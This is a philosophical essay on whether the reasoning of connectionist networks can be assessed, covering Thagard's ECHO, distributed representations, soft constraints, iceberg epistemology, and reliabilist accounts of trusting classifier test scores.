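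One way to assess that contribution is to use Goldman's notion of conditional reliability. We can treat the whole run, from the programmer's list to the settled state, as one process and ask how often the accepted propositions are true when the list is accurate. To answer this, we would need many cases where people later found out the truth but the programmer did not know it when writing the list. Famous scientific revolutions are poor test cases because everyone knows which theory won.

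The journal that published ECHO printed commentaries with the article, and some of them concern what the program can show. In *New science for old* (1989), the psychologists Bruce Mangan and Stephen Palmer see a paradox: Thagard's view of science is progressive and holistic, but ECHO's architecture looks inductive to them, as if science began with data and built theories on top. They also think the program makes too little use of what connectionism offers.

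The first part of this criticism is only partly right, since activation also flows from hypotheses to evidence and can lead the network to reject an observation. But ECHO cannot reinterpret an observation or generate a new hypothesis. The programmer decides what the propositions are and which ones explain which, and in a case like Lavoisier's those decisions involve much of the scientific reasoning. An assessor who looked only at the network would miss those decisions.

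*The General Approach*, a class summary of Thagard's reply, reports that another commentator, Eric Dietrich, could not tell whether the theory of explanatory coherence belonged to psychology or to the philosophy of science. Dietrich thought it made slightly more sense as psychology, because he saw no point to ECHO if the theory was philosophical. Thagard answered that the theory should ideally belong to both fields, though this might not always work out perfectly, and that ECHO was meant to develop the theory in more depth.

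The two readings call for different tests. If ECHO is a theory of how people think, it succeeds when its results match human judgments, including mistaken ones, and comparisons like Schank and Ranney's are the right test. If it is a theory of how people ought to evaluate hypotheses, a close match with human judgments supports it only to the extent that those judgments are reliable.

Thagard's *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* compares ECHO with probabilistic networks and describes an unresolved tension between philosophers who understand scientific inference in terms of probability and those who understand it in terms of explanation. Probabilities would give an assessor more to check, because they have to obey known laws. Two contradictory hypotheses can never have probabilities that add up to more than 1, and if a forecaster gives many events a probability of 0.8, about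 80 per cent of them should happen. ECHO's activations obey no such laws, and an activation of 0.85 doesn't mean that a hypothesis has an 85 per cent chance of being true. But a probabilistic network needs numbers for how likely each piece of evidence would be if a hypothesis were true or false. It is hard to say what those numbers were for Lavoisier, though he did write about what he thought his theory explained.

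Thagard later argued that explanatory coherence can indicate that a theory is at least approximately true if the theory keeps explaining new facts and scientists also come to explain why it works. This test is more demanding than fit at a single moment because a false theory is less likely to keep passing it. But the test depends on how a theory fares over time, which a single settled state of the network doesn't show.

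### Thagard's problem for Goldman

All of this assumes that each unit stands for a proposition. Thagard's paper on Goldman ends by discussing problems that arise for Goldman's general project if connectionists use distributed representations instead.

In ECHO, one unit stands for "Oxygen has weight", and that proposition is treated as accepted if the unit's activation is positive when the network settles. An assessor can therefore easily list the accepted propositions and check whether each is true. Goldman's truth ratio counts beliefs, so calculating it requires such a list. In a network with distributed representations, no single unit stands for "Oxygen has weight", so someone has to show which beliefs, if any, the network's internal states contain before a truth ratio can be calculated for them.

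*Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* (Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman, 2011) reports the philosopher Paul Churchland's argument that much of what people call knowledge, in humans and other animals, is know-how that has little or nothing to do with holding propositions true. Churchland concludes that a reliabilist theory of knowledge needs neither beliefs nor truth. The paper calls this claim striking, since standard reliabilism relies on both. A theory like Churchland's would need some other measure of success, such as how well an animal finds food or avoids predators. An assessor could apply that measure without finding any propositions in the animal's brain.

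## Why distributed representations have no obvious inference steps

Thagard's problem was that nobody can list the beliefs of a network with distributed representations by reading the labels of its units. The network's inferences are just as hard to find, because an inference step needs premises and the network stores what it has learned in weights that many items share.

### Two associations in four weights

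A network with two input units and two output units has four weights, which is enough to store two associations. Let the input pattern (1, 1) stand for "dog" and the output pattern (0.6, 0.2) for "barks". Let the input (1, −1) stand for "cat" and the output (0.2, 0.4) for "purrs". To store the association between dogs and barking, we multiply each output activation by each input activation and halve the result. This gives a contribution to each of the four weights. We then do the same for cats and purring, and add the contributions together:

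| Connection | From "dog–barks" | From "cat–purrs" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

When the input is "dog", the first output unit receives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 and the second receives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is the pattern for "barks". When the input is "cat", they receive 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, which is the pattern for "purrs". Both calculations use all four weights. Krieger (1993), in *Connectionism, Naturalized Epistemology, and Eliminative Materialism*, calls this superpositional storage, because the items are superimposed in the same weights.

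The network keeps only the totals, and we can't recover what went into them from the totals alone. Storing two different associations, from (1, 0) to (0.4, 0.3) and from (0, 1) to (0.2, −0.1), could produce the same four weights.

A person who kept the middle columns of the table can also work out how much each association contributed to an output. For example, the input (1, 0), halfway between "dog" and "cat", produces the output (0.4, 0.3). The dog association contributed 0.3 of the first number and 0.1 of the second, and the cat association contributed the rest. So the person can say which stored item produced the output, although only by degree. Subtracting the cat column from the weights would delete the cat association and leave the dog association intact, so "dog" would still produce (0.6, 0.2), while "cat" would produce (0, 0).

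This works because the output units add up what they receive. Suppose a unit instead has an activation of 1 if its input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, and that two stored items contribute 0.3 each. If the threshold is 0.5, removing either item turns the unit off, so each seems responsible for the whole output. If the threshold is 0.2, removing either one changes nothing, so neither seems responsible. The contributions still add up to the unit's input, but they no longer divide its output into shares.

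### A network that judges sentences

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argue that for some networks it makes no sense to ask which stored item produced an answer. Their example, Network A, has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input is a sentence coded as 16 binary digits. "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, where the first eight digits stand for dogs and the last eight for fur. They trained the network by backpropagation on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins". They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

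The network also gave the right answers to two sentences that were not in the training set, "yes" to "Cats have legs" and "no" to "Cats have scales". The answer about legs resembles an inference, because a person could have reached it by analogy. The training set included "Dogs have legs" and presented cats as similar to dogs in having fur, paws and fleas. But no part of the network represents any one of those sentences. Each weight helps to encode many of them, and many weights contribute to every answer.

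People ordinarily think of beliefs as separate states, each of which can be active on one occasion and idle on another. Ramsey and colleagues illustrate this with Inspector Clouseau questioning a butler, who says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used either belief or both. People ordinarily assume that there is usually a fact about which he used.

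Anyone who judges Clouseau's inference needs to know which belief led to his conclusion. Suppose he learned about the hotel from a reliable notice but guessed about the train. On Goldman's theory, his conclusion is justified if it came from the belief about the hotel, and unjustified if it came only from the guess.

The three philosophers trained a second network, Network B, on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs". If a program stored each sentence separately, comparing the versions with and without the new sentence would show where it is stored. Networks A and B differ in many places, and none of the differences corresponds to the extra sentence alone. The comparison is weaker evidence if the two networks started from different random weights, since they would then probably have differed even after training on identical sentences. But the four-weight network supports the same point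 without this problem, because adding the cat association changes every weight.

Ramsey and colleagues also claim that the many possible networks that encode "Dogs have fur" share nothing that connectionist theory can describe. If so, nobody could state a rule about that belief that applied across networks. Later work by Laakso and Cottrell counts against this claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they compared networks with different structures trained on the same task and found strongly similar activation patterns.

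The 1990 paper argues that if human memory works like Network A, then people don't have beliefs of the kind that common sense describes. It does not claim that human memory does work like this, and it calls its networks tiny toys. Someone assessing an artificial network doesn't need to settle the question about humans first, only whether that network stores its information the way Network A does.

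### Whether activation patterns can serve as premises

Sentences that share the same weights may still have separate activation patterns. When Network A processes "Dogs have fur", its four hidden units show the pattern (21, 75, 73, 12). Every other sentence produces a different pattern, so we could treat each pattern as the network's representation of the sentence that produced it.

Ramsey and colleagues reply that activation patterns don't last as beliefs do. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, including when they weren't thinking about it. A network has only one activation pattern at a time, and keeps it only while processing the corresponding input.

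This reply is stronger for beliefs than for inferences. The premises of an inference need to be present only when the inference happens, but in Network A they are absent even then. When the network processes "Cats have legs", its hidden units show the pattern for that sentence, not the patterns for "Dogs have legs" or "Cats have paws". An assessor can find the question and the answer in the activations, but nothing that could count as a reason for the answer.

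Larger networks may come closer to having inference steps. Activation in Network A flows once from input to output, and critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that such networks are too weak to explain even short-term memory. A network with many layers, or with connections that feed earlier activations back in, could go through several patterns in a row, and some of these might stand for intermediate conclusions. People can also sometimes identify what the patterns mean. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, developed one characteristic pattern for consonants and another for vowels, each spread across all its hidden units. The philosopher Nicholas Shea has proposed that the clusters such patterns form carry the meaning, which would make it possible to compare networks of different designs.

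Another suggestion is that a stored belief is a disposition to produce a certain pattern. A sugar cube is disposed to dissolve even while it is dry, and Network A is disposed to produce (21, 75, 73, 12) even while it is processing something else. Ramsey and colleagues accept that these dispositions last. But the same weights produce all of them, so they see no way for one disposition to help produce an answer while another plays no part.

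Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects that this argument depends on confusing how an item is stored with what it does. A representation may be spread across the whole network and still have effects of its own. Similarly, geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle cell anaemia, although the gene's complex chemical structure may have no special importance in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which one can add or delete a single distributed item, much as we deleted the cat association.

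Egan's objection shows that superposed storage does not by itself prevent stored items from having separate effects, but it doesn't provide a way to find those effects. An assessor could remove an item and see whether the answer changes, for instance by training Network A again without "Dogs have legs", but this kind of test can mislead even when it concerns people. In another example from the 1990 paper, Alice goes to her office because she wants to talk to her research assistant. She also wants to send some e-mail from there, and that might have been enough to make her go, so removing the actual cause might leave her action unchanged.

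In Alice's case, we would still ordinarily say that one desire was active and the other was not. Network A seems to have nothing that corresponds to this difference. Even if an assessor could describe in full what would happen after removing each training sentence, or any group of them, there might be no further fact about which sentences the network had "used".

Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network could contain separate encodings that nobody has noticed. Similarly, a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, so that a person inspecting the memory could hardly tell where the sentence is, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. They think it is up to their critics to show that networks like theirs contain something similar. Researchers who look for circuits inside trained networks are now doing part of that work.

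### Rules, structure and soft constraints

Even if we found the premises, we would also need a rule that applies to them. In the lamp proof, the rule for "and" could apply because "The lamp is on" was part of the longer sentence.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argue that human thought needs representations with this kind of structure. Their main evidence is that people who have certain mental abilities also have closely related ones. People who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John", and anyone who can infer P from "P and (Q and R)" can also infer it from "P and Q". This is easy to explain if a system operates on the parts of sentences, since it uses the same rule in both cases. A network, by contrast, can learn to recognize one of the sentences about John and Mary without the other.

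The argument also applies to localist networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the difference between localist and distributed representation usually matters little for their purposes. If a network like ECHO had one unit for "A and B" and another for "A", the first unit would not contain the second. A programmer could add a link so that the first activates the second, but would have to add a similar link for every other such pair of sentences.

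A logician can check the rule for "and" once, and the result holds for all sentences. But if a network has learned each inference separately, its success with one gives an assessor little reason to expect success with another of the same form.

*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents the argument as a dilemma. If networks merely associate unstructured representations, they cannot account for much of human thought. If they process structured representations, they only show how a brain might carry out a symbolic program. An assessor might welcome the second possibility, because someone who knew that a network was carrying out a symbolic program could ignore the weights and check the program's steps against its rules.

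Several philosophers have replied that symbolic systems face the same difficulty, since a programmer can also write symbolic rules that handle "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". Some evidence also points to a middle way between the two halves of the dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, networks can represent "John loves Mary" with a pattern that doesn't explicitly represent John, love or Mary, and work by the philosopher David Chalmers in 1990 indicated that they can process such patterns correctly without first extracting the parts. Such a network responds to the structure of a sentence, but an assessor would find no step at which it separates the parts.

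In *Proper treatment of connectionism*, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defends another middle position, describing networks as satisfying many soft constraints at once. A soft constraint, unlike a hard one, can be overridden if enough others oppose it. At a higher level of description, the network may seem to apply hard rules one after another, but that description will usually be only approximate.

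For example, suppose a network must settle whether P and Q are true under three constraints: "P is true", with a weight of 3; "If P then Q", with a weight of 2; and "Q is false", with a weight that we can vary. The penalty for a state is the total weight of the constraints it violates, and the network settles in the state with the lowest penalty.

| State | Cost if "Q is false" weighs 1 | Cost if "Q is false" weighs 2.5 |
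|---|---|---|
| P true, Q true | 1 | 2.5 |
| P true, Q false | 2 | 2 |
| P false, Q false | 3 | 3 |
| P false, Q true | 4 | 5.5 |

When "Q is false" has a weight of 1, the network accepts both P and Q, just as if it had applied modus ponens. When the weight is 2.5, it accepts P but rejects Q and the conditional. In both cases the network follows the rule of lowest penalty, which agrees with modus ponens only while the evidence against Q is weak. An observer who saw only cases with weak evidence against Q would think that the network followed modus ponens as a rule.

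Soft constraints can also produce exact results. Smolensky's *Harmonic Grammars for Formal Languages* shows that they can specify formal languages, which are sets of strings with precise rules of formation, like the sentences of a logical calculus. Linguists usually specify such a language by rules that rewrite one string as another, step by step. Smolensky instead treats the well-formed strings as the best solutions to a set of constraints. So a system can distinguish exactly between correct and incorrect outputs without going through a sequence of steps, and an assessor can check whether an output is correct even if it has no derivation.

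In a passage that Ramsey and colleagues quote, Smolensky acknowledges that when a network fails because it has represented the world wrongly, it may be impossible to trace the failure to any particular state or part of a state. An assessor may therefore know that the answer is wrong but, unlike someone checking a proof, be unable to locate the error.

Philosophers disagree about whether such networks follow rules. Terence Horgan and John Tienson think that networks contain representations, but that only "soft laws", which hold approximately, govern how one representation changes into the next. Kenneth Aizawa answers that if we can describe a network's states as representations, we can also write hard rules for them. Guarini replies that such rules are irrelevant because they are not the kind that help anyone model thought. They wouldn't help an assessor much either. A list of what follows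 each pattern in a given network only records the network's behaviour, however exactly. Nobody has shown that the entries lead from truths to truths, as logicians have shown for modus ponens.

### Inference and association

In *Literal Perceptual Inference*, Kiefer (2017) argues that the lack of structured steps does not count against calling a network's processing inference. Kiefer adopts the philosopher Gilbert Harman's account of inference as a change in a person's whole view. On this account, the premises are all the person's earlier beliefs, and the conclusion is the whole resulting set. The process makes the beliefs fit together better while changing as few of them as possible.

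Harman developed this account partly because of cases like the one in the table. Someone who believes P and "If P then Q" may find Q so implausible that they reject the conditional. Logic shows that P, the conditional and the denial of Q can't all be true, but which one to give up depends on everything else the person believes.

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defines inference more strictly. In his view, a person infers a conclusion only if they think it because the structure of the premises fits a rule. If they think it because they have often met the two ideas together, it is merely an association. Kiefer replies that this test fails for inductive inferences such as "It's raining, so the streets are wet". The strength of this inference depends on how often the streets are wet when it rains. The strength of a learned association from rain to wet streets depends on the same proportion in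 the cases the learner has observed. Neither depends on the internal structure of the two thoughts.

Some learning mechanisms produce associations that are stronger in one direction than the other, although Mandelbaum suggests that associations, unlike inferences, run equally in both. Suppose a learner sees rain on 20 days and wet streets on 30, including 18 days with both. The streets are wet on 90 per cent of rainy days, but it rains on only 60 per cent of the days with wet streets. A network with a separate connection for each direction can weight one more heavily than the other, and Kiefer points out that connections between neurons also work in one direction at a time.

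Kiefer distinguishes inferences from other mental transitions by their tendency to lead from truths to truths, in imagined cases as well as actual ones. This is close to Goldman's conditional reliability. Oddly, it changes the classical order, because an assessor would have to establish that a type of transition is reliable before deciding whether it is an inference. It also seems to follow that nobody can reason badly. Kiefer's preferred answer is that people who appear to reason badly have misrepresented the problem and then reasoned well about the wrong one. That may describe some mistakes, but it would make step-by-step checking much less useful, since every step would pass and the error would always lie in how the person represented the problem.

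Kiefer's argument makes it harder to deny that networks infer, but it doesn't identify small steps for an assessor to judge. If the premises of an inference are everything the system holds and the conclusion is its whole new state, then each run of the network is one very large step. One of Kiefer's examples, a 1983 network by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, has smaller steps. Each unit stands for a proposition and switches on with a probability that depends on the other units. Kiefer describes each update as equivalent to applying Bayes's rule, the standard rule for adjusting probabilities to evidence. Although the units work in parallel, an assessor could compare a single update with that rule because each unit has its own proposition. Distributed representations prevent this comparison because no update is about a particular proposition.

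*The Network Phenomenon*, which Downes wrote in 1990 (Downes, 2009), proposes using "relevant similarity" to separate good transitions from bad ones if structure can't. The similarity can be in an inference's content or in its form. In the case of content, a generalization from a sample is good if the sample is relevantly similar to the whole group, and bad if the sample is too small or too unusual to establish that similarity. In the case of form, a person learns modus ponens from examples such as "If I am in Edmonton, then I am in Alberta", and can judge a new inference by whether its form resembles that of inferences that worked before.

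This standard suits networks, which naturally treat similar inputs in similar ways, and it doesn't require anyone to identify a rule. But it depends heavily on what counts as "relevant". The argument "If I am in Edmonton, I am in Alberta; I am not in Edmonton; so I am not in Alberta" looks much like modus ponens, yet a person in Calgary could use it to reach a false conclusion from true premises. To reject it, an assessor needs a measure of similarity that gives the word "not" more weight than everything the argument shares with modus ponens. In logic, stating such a measure amounts to stating the rule. Where there is no rule to state, the assessor has to learn which similarities matter by checking which inferences succeed, which means relying on the track record again.

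### Iceberg epistemology

Human reasoning may also depend on information that never appears as a premise. David Henderson and Terence Horgan have developed a view that they call iceberg epistemology, because the reasons that a person can state are, on this view, only the visible part of what makes a belief justified. Horgan describes the hidden part as background information with four features:

1. Together with much else, it helps to support the belief.
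2. It is implicit in the lasting structure of the person's cognitive system.
3. The person doesn't represent it explicitly while forming the belief.
4. It nevertheless helps to explain why the belief forms.

They call this information morphological content. The four-weight network has a very simple analogue. When the input is (1, 0), both stored associations affect the output, but the network displays neither. Another example is people's tendency to interpret shading as if light came from above, which helps them tell bumps from hollows. They are aware of the shapes they see but, as Kiefer notes, not normally of the assumption about light.

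The argument for morphological content comes from the frame problem, also called "the relevance problem". *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* describes it as a long-standing problem for theories that treat thinking as the manipulation of representations by rules. Suppose a woman hears a crash in the kitchen and comes to believe that the cat has knocked over a vase. She would not have believed this if she had thought that the cat was at the vet's, that a builder was working in the kitchen or that the noise came from a radio. Almost any information could matter in some circumstances, yet she forms the belief at once, without going through these possibilities.

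If a person had to make every relevant piece of information explicit before using it, she would first have to find it among everything she knows. Checking 10,000 stored beliefs one at a time would take 10,000 checks. But two beliefs may matter together when neither matters alone, so she would also have to check combinations, and 10,000 beliefs form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. Each check could also depend on further background knowledge. Henderson and Horgan conclude that people, who often form beliefs competently, must take much of this information into account without making it explicit.

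Connectionist networks suggest how a system could use what it has learned without a separate retrieval step. The input activates some units, and the weights, which store what the network has learned, affect how that activation spreads to other units. The network doesn't first search for the weights that contain useful information.

A defender of explicit rules could object that a mind doesn't have to search everything. It could use an index, much as a reader uses a library catalogue to find books about cats without looking at every book. This is a good objection to the claim that only networks can deal with relevance. But it doesn't refute the whole argument, because a catalogue is useful only if its arrangement already reflects which books belong together, and the reader benefits from this information without considering it. A mind with a good index would therefore also rely on information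 built into its structure.

Krieger raises a different doubt. Networks had so far handled much smaller domains than symbolic programs, so it was no surprise that they had less trouble finding what was relevant. This was a fair warning in 1993, but networks trained on large collections of text now respond to a far wider range of information, which weakens the point about size. People still have to test whether a network uses the right information in a particular case.

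A more damaging criticism concerns the fourth feature, Horgan's requirement that the implicit information help explain why the belief forms. Iceberg epistemology takes its account of how implicit information works from connectionism. If that information is superposed in the same weights, the argument about Network A applies to it too, and there may be no fact about which pieces of background produced a particular belief. The woman in the example may know that her cat often jumps onto the shelf, and she may also have a groundless conviction that cats are malicious. If we cannot separate the effects of the two, we cannot say whether her belief rests on a good reason or a prejudice.

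Henderson and Horgan could reply that the background explains the belief as a whole, which would fit their claim that it supports the belief as a whole. Whether the woman's belief is justified would then depend on the general quality of her background information and how well it guides her. This seems the best reply, but an assessor who accepted it could not judge the implicit part item by item and would have to judge it by how often it leads to true beliefs.

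Checking explicit steps is still useful on this view. A 2011 chapter by Henderson and Horgan, as summarized on PhilPeople, recommends studying both the conscious, accessible factors and the full set of factors that matter, many of which a person may be able to access only partly and piece by piece. If the woman says the cat must have done it because nobody else is at home, we can check whether the conclusion follows and whether she has reason to think nobody else is there. But another person could give the same argument with much worse background information, and this check would give the same result for both.

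### Which conditions fail

The second stage of the classical order required identifiable steps, rules that someone has already assessed, and a known way of combining the merits of the steps. Network A fails the first requirement because it goes from question to answer without representing any premises in between. Whether it fails in principle depends on what we ask. We can easily identify the transition from question to answer and the effects of removing a training sentence. But if the common-sense question is which sentences the network actually used, there may be nothing to discover, however good the tools. This isn't true of every distributed network. The four-weight network has separable items, and a larger network may go through patterns that stand for intermediate conclusions.

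The requirement that rules be assessed is unmet mainly for practical reasons. As with ECHO, the exact rule for computing activations has no particular connection with truth. Regularities at the level of meaning, such as the approximate modus ponens of the soft constraints, do have one, though with exceptions. Those exceptions are acceptable because the classical order can also work with rules that are only probable. Researchers could use a soft regularity to judge single transitions if they could identify it and measure how often it leads from truths to truths and when it fails.

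It is harder to see how to combine the merits of the steps. A good step in a proof stays good whatever else the writer believes, but in a system of soft constraints, changing the weight of "Q is false" can make the system reject Q instead of accepting it. The value of one regularity therefore depends on all the others that are active. An assessor can deal with this in a small network by calculating every case, but nobody has a general formula for a large one. If Henderson and Horgan are right about the frame problem, any reasoner with a lot of background information will rely on some that never becomes a step, so even a perfect score on the explicit steps would leave part of the reasoning unexamined.

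## What an aggregate track record establishes

An assessor who cannot find a network's inference steps can still count how often its answers are right. The image classifier labeled 950 of 1,000 photographs correctly, but its developers want to know how often it will be right about new photographs. Estimating that from the test result takes a short calculation and several assumptions, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions.

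### From a score to a range

Suppose the classifier has a fixed probability of labelling a randomly drawn photograph correctly. A second random sample of 1,000 photographs would probably give a slightly different score, perhaps 943 or 957. The standard error measures this variation. For a proportion p in a sample of n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.0069. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, giving an accuracy of roughly 93.6 to 96.4 per cent.

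The "95 per cent" in the name describes the method. If developers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. People therefore trust the interval on reliabilist grounds, because the procedure behind it is usually right, although nobody can tell whether it is right this time.

Larger samples give narrower intervals, but halving the width takes four times as many photographs. A score of 95 out of 100 gives an interval of about 90.7 to 99.3 per cent, and a score of 9,500 out of 10,000 gives 94.6 to 95.4 per cent.

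The formula fails when a system makes no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. The developers can instead ask which error rates would make a perfect score unlikely. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the probability of 300 correct outputs in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. So after 300 trials without an error, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. In general, the upper limit after n trials without an error is about 3/n. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

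These limits matter for long chains of reasoning. A chain of fifty independent steps needs a success rate of about 0.999 per step to come out right 95 per cent of the time. To establish that rate by testing, an assessor would need about 3,000 trials of a step without an error, and no number of trials would bring the upper limit on the error rate down to zero. A logician, by contrast, can prove that a rule preserves truth without running any trials.

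### What the range leaves out

The interval accounts only for chance in which test cases were sampled, and it assumes that the cases are independent. If the 1,000 photographs were frames from 20 videos, and the classifier got all the frames of a video right or all of them wrong, the test would provide little more information than a test on 20 photographs.

Estimating a classifier's accuracy from its test score also assumes that nobody chose the classifier because of that score. Suppose developers train 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 94 per cent, and test each on its own 1,000 photographs. The best of the 20 will typically score about 95.4 per cent by luck alone. Testing the winner again on new photographs removes this advantage. A similar problem affects any appeal to the successes of deep learning in general, because nobody has a record of the countless failed attempts to train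 a reliable network, as Duede (2022) observes in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*.

The most important assumption is that the test cases and the cases in use come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as common in use as in the test. The classifier was right on 98 per cent of daytime photographs and 68 per cent of night ones, and only a tenth of the test photographs were taken at night. If half the photographs in use are taken at night, its accuracy will be about 83 per cent, far below the bottom of the interval. The interval would still be correct for the mixture of photographs in the test.

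Developers usually draw the test set at random from the same source as the training set, so the test data resemble the training data but may not resemble the data the network is later used on. Duede explains that many different networks can fit the same training data and score equally well on the test, yet behave very differently afterwards. If every dog in a collection of photographs stands on grass, one network might learn to recognize dogs by their shape and another by the grass. No test drawn from that collection would distinguish the two networks, but a photograph of a dog in snow would.

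Duede also points out that many kinds of real-world data have "fat tails", meaning that extreme events are much more common than in normally distributed data. A test set may include many of these events and still miss others. This matters less when each output is either right or wrong, because the interval holds however varied the cases are, as long as the test cases are a random sample of the cases in use. Fat tails do more harm when a network predicts quantities, because one enormous error can outweigh thousands of small ones. They also do more harm when developers collected their test cases in a convenient way that left out the extremes.

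Duede concludes that test performance, which he calls a "brute inductive" consideration, cannot by itself justify scientists in believing that a network is reliable. He is right about uses that differ from the test. But for cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, the interval is good evidence on its own, and calculating it doesn't require understanding the network.

### Computational reliabilism

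Other evidence can help show whether a good score will last. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) defends computational reliabilism, a form of process reliabilism for algorithms. Durán first developed it for computer simulations, including in a 2018 paper with Nico Formanek. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. By "true", Durán means adequate for the purpose at hand. The person does not need to trace how the algorithm reached the output.

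Durán regards reliability as a propensity, meaning what the algorithm would usually do over an appropriate range of cases, if they arose. Durán called the view frequentist in an earlier unpublished manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, and says in the 2025 chapter that the choice between the two interpretations makes no difference to its argument. But the choice does affect what a test can establish. A system with 40 correct outputs and no errors would be perfectly reliable if reliability were just the proportion of correct outputs so far. If reliability is a propensity, those outputs are only evidence of it, and they leave room for an error rate of up to about 7 per cent.

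Nobody can observe a propensity directly, so Durán looks for "reliability indicators", which he sorts into three types:

- Technical performance includes accuracy, error rates, checks against independent data and the past record of the methods used. Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly here because its makers had not tested the software thoroughly and had built in no backup safety mechanism.
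- Scientific practice includes the knowledge of the experts involved and the algorithm's connection with established theories.
- Social assessment includes debate, replication and the scrutiny of a wider community.

Durán's main example of why technical performance isn't enough is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort photographs of faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 photographs showed people without criminal convictions, and about 730 showed people whom courts had convicted or the police were seeking. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which Durán takes to mean that it was right about 95 per cent of the time. The measure is actually the probability that the network ranks a random photograph from the "criminal" group above a random one from the other group. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly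 assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. This suggests that the original network had found some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

Durán nevertheless denies that Wu and Zhang were justified in believing that anyone was a criminal because of their facial traits. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and their network had no connection with research on crime. He compares the network with Ptolemy's model of the planets, which made accurate predictions but misrepresented how planets move.

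His verdict is plausible, but it doesn't obviously follow from his definition. If the network really had a propensity to be right about 95 per cent of the people it would be used to assess, its outputs would be justified under that definition, even if they had little to do with criminology. The comparison with Ptolemy has a similar weakness. An astronomer could reasonably rely on Ptolemy's model to predict where Mars would appear, even though its account of the planets' motions was false.

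A better explanation is that the missing indicators give us reason to doubt that the score would hold in use. Suppose the network is right about 95 per cent of the people in each group. With the test's mixture of photographs, about 93 per cent of its "criminal" labels would be correct. But in a town where 100 of the 10,000 inhabitants are criminals, it would label 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people "criminal", so only 95 of the 590 labels, or 16 per cent, would be correct. The test's own labels also recorded what courts and police had done, which is not quite the same as who had committed a crime.

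On this reading, the indicators help an assessor find out whether an algorithm is reliable, but the reliability itself justifies the algorithm's outputs. Durán sometimes seems to require more, since he writes that a reliable algorithm must have been built and maintained with such indicators. An algorithm without them would then count as unreliable even if it were almost always right, and the theory would no longer be a simple form of reliabilism.

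An indicator of the third type can reveal that a test measured the wrong thing. Durán discusses a system that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated asthma patients as low risk, a finding he calls statistically accurate. But physicians expected the system to compare patients who received the same care, whereas its predictions reflected differences in care. "Low risk" could therefore be a correct prediction for asthma patients under their usual treatment and a dangerous guide to who can safely go home. A high score for predicting outcomes under usual treatment would not show that the system is safe to use for that decision.

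The other indicators matter most when a system has produced few outputs that anyone can check. A team using BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers argued that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against other viruses, and the team largely accepted this. According to Durán, further laboratory tests supported the suggestion. One success is hardly a track record, so confidence in the suggestion had to come mainly from medical knowledge and the debate. Durán admits that he cannot say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict, so his theory doesn't produce anything as definite as an interval.

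### Instruments and experts

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He asks where this justification comes from if test performance is not enough, and compares networks with instruments and experts.

Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees electrons in a gas, which free more electrons until the charge is large enough to detect. People can rely on such a process without understanding it, once they have found out by experiment when the instrument works. Seventeenth-century astronomers, for example, used telescopes without knowing the optical principles behind them. Duede thinks a neural network is different because a learned function connects its inputs to its outputs, and the physics of the computer only carries out that function.

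A trained network is fixed, so it always gives the same label to the same photograph, but no known law connects the cases people have tested with those they haven't. Mercury expands smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 10 and 30 degrees will also be nearly right at 20. A network that labels two photographs correctly may still mislabel a third that looks to people like a mixture of the two.

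Other instruments, such as computer simulations, carry out a procedure that scientists have justified in advance. Nobody checks every step when a computer simulates a double pendulum, but scientists can defend both the equations and the method for solving them approximately. Justifying the procedure in advance resembles the first stage of the classical order. Scientists know a neural network's arithmetic but not what principles, if any, it implements, so they have nothing comparable to defend.

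A physicist may trust a mathematician's word that a theorem is true because of the mathematician's reputation and because other mathematicians have reviewed the proof. Duede holds that this trust is acceptable only because somebody has examined the proof itself. He argues that nobody can examine a network's reasons for its outputs in this way, even if it has them. He was writing in 2022 about networks that classify and predict. Language models now write out reasons that a reader can check, although those may not be the reasons that produced the answer.

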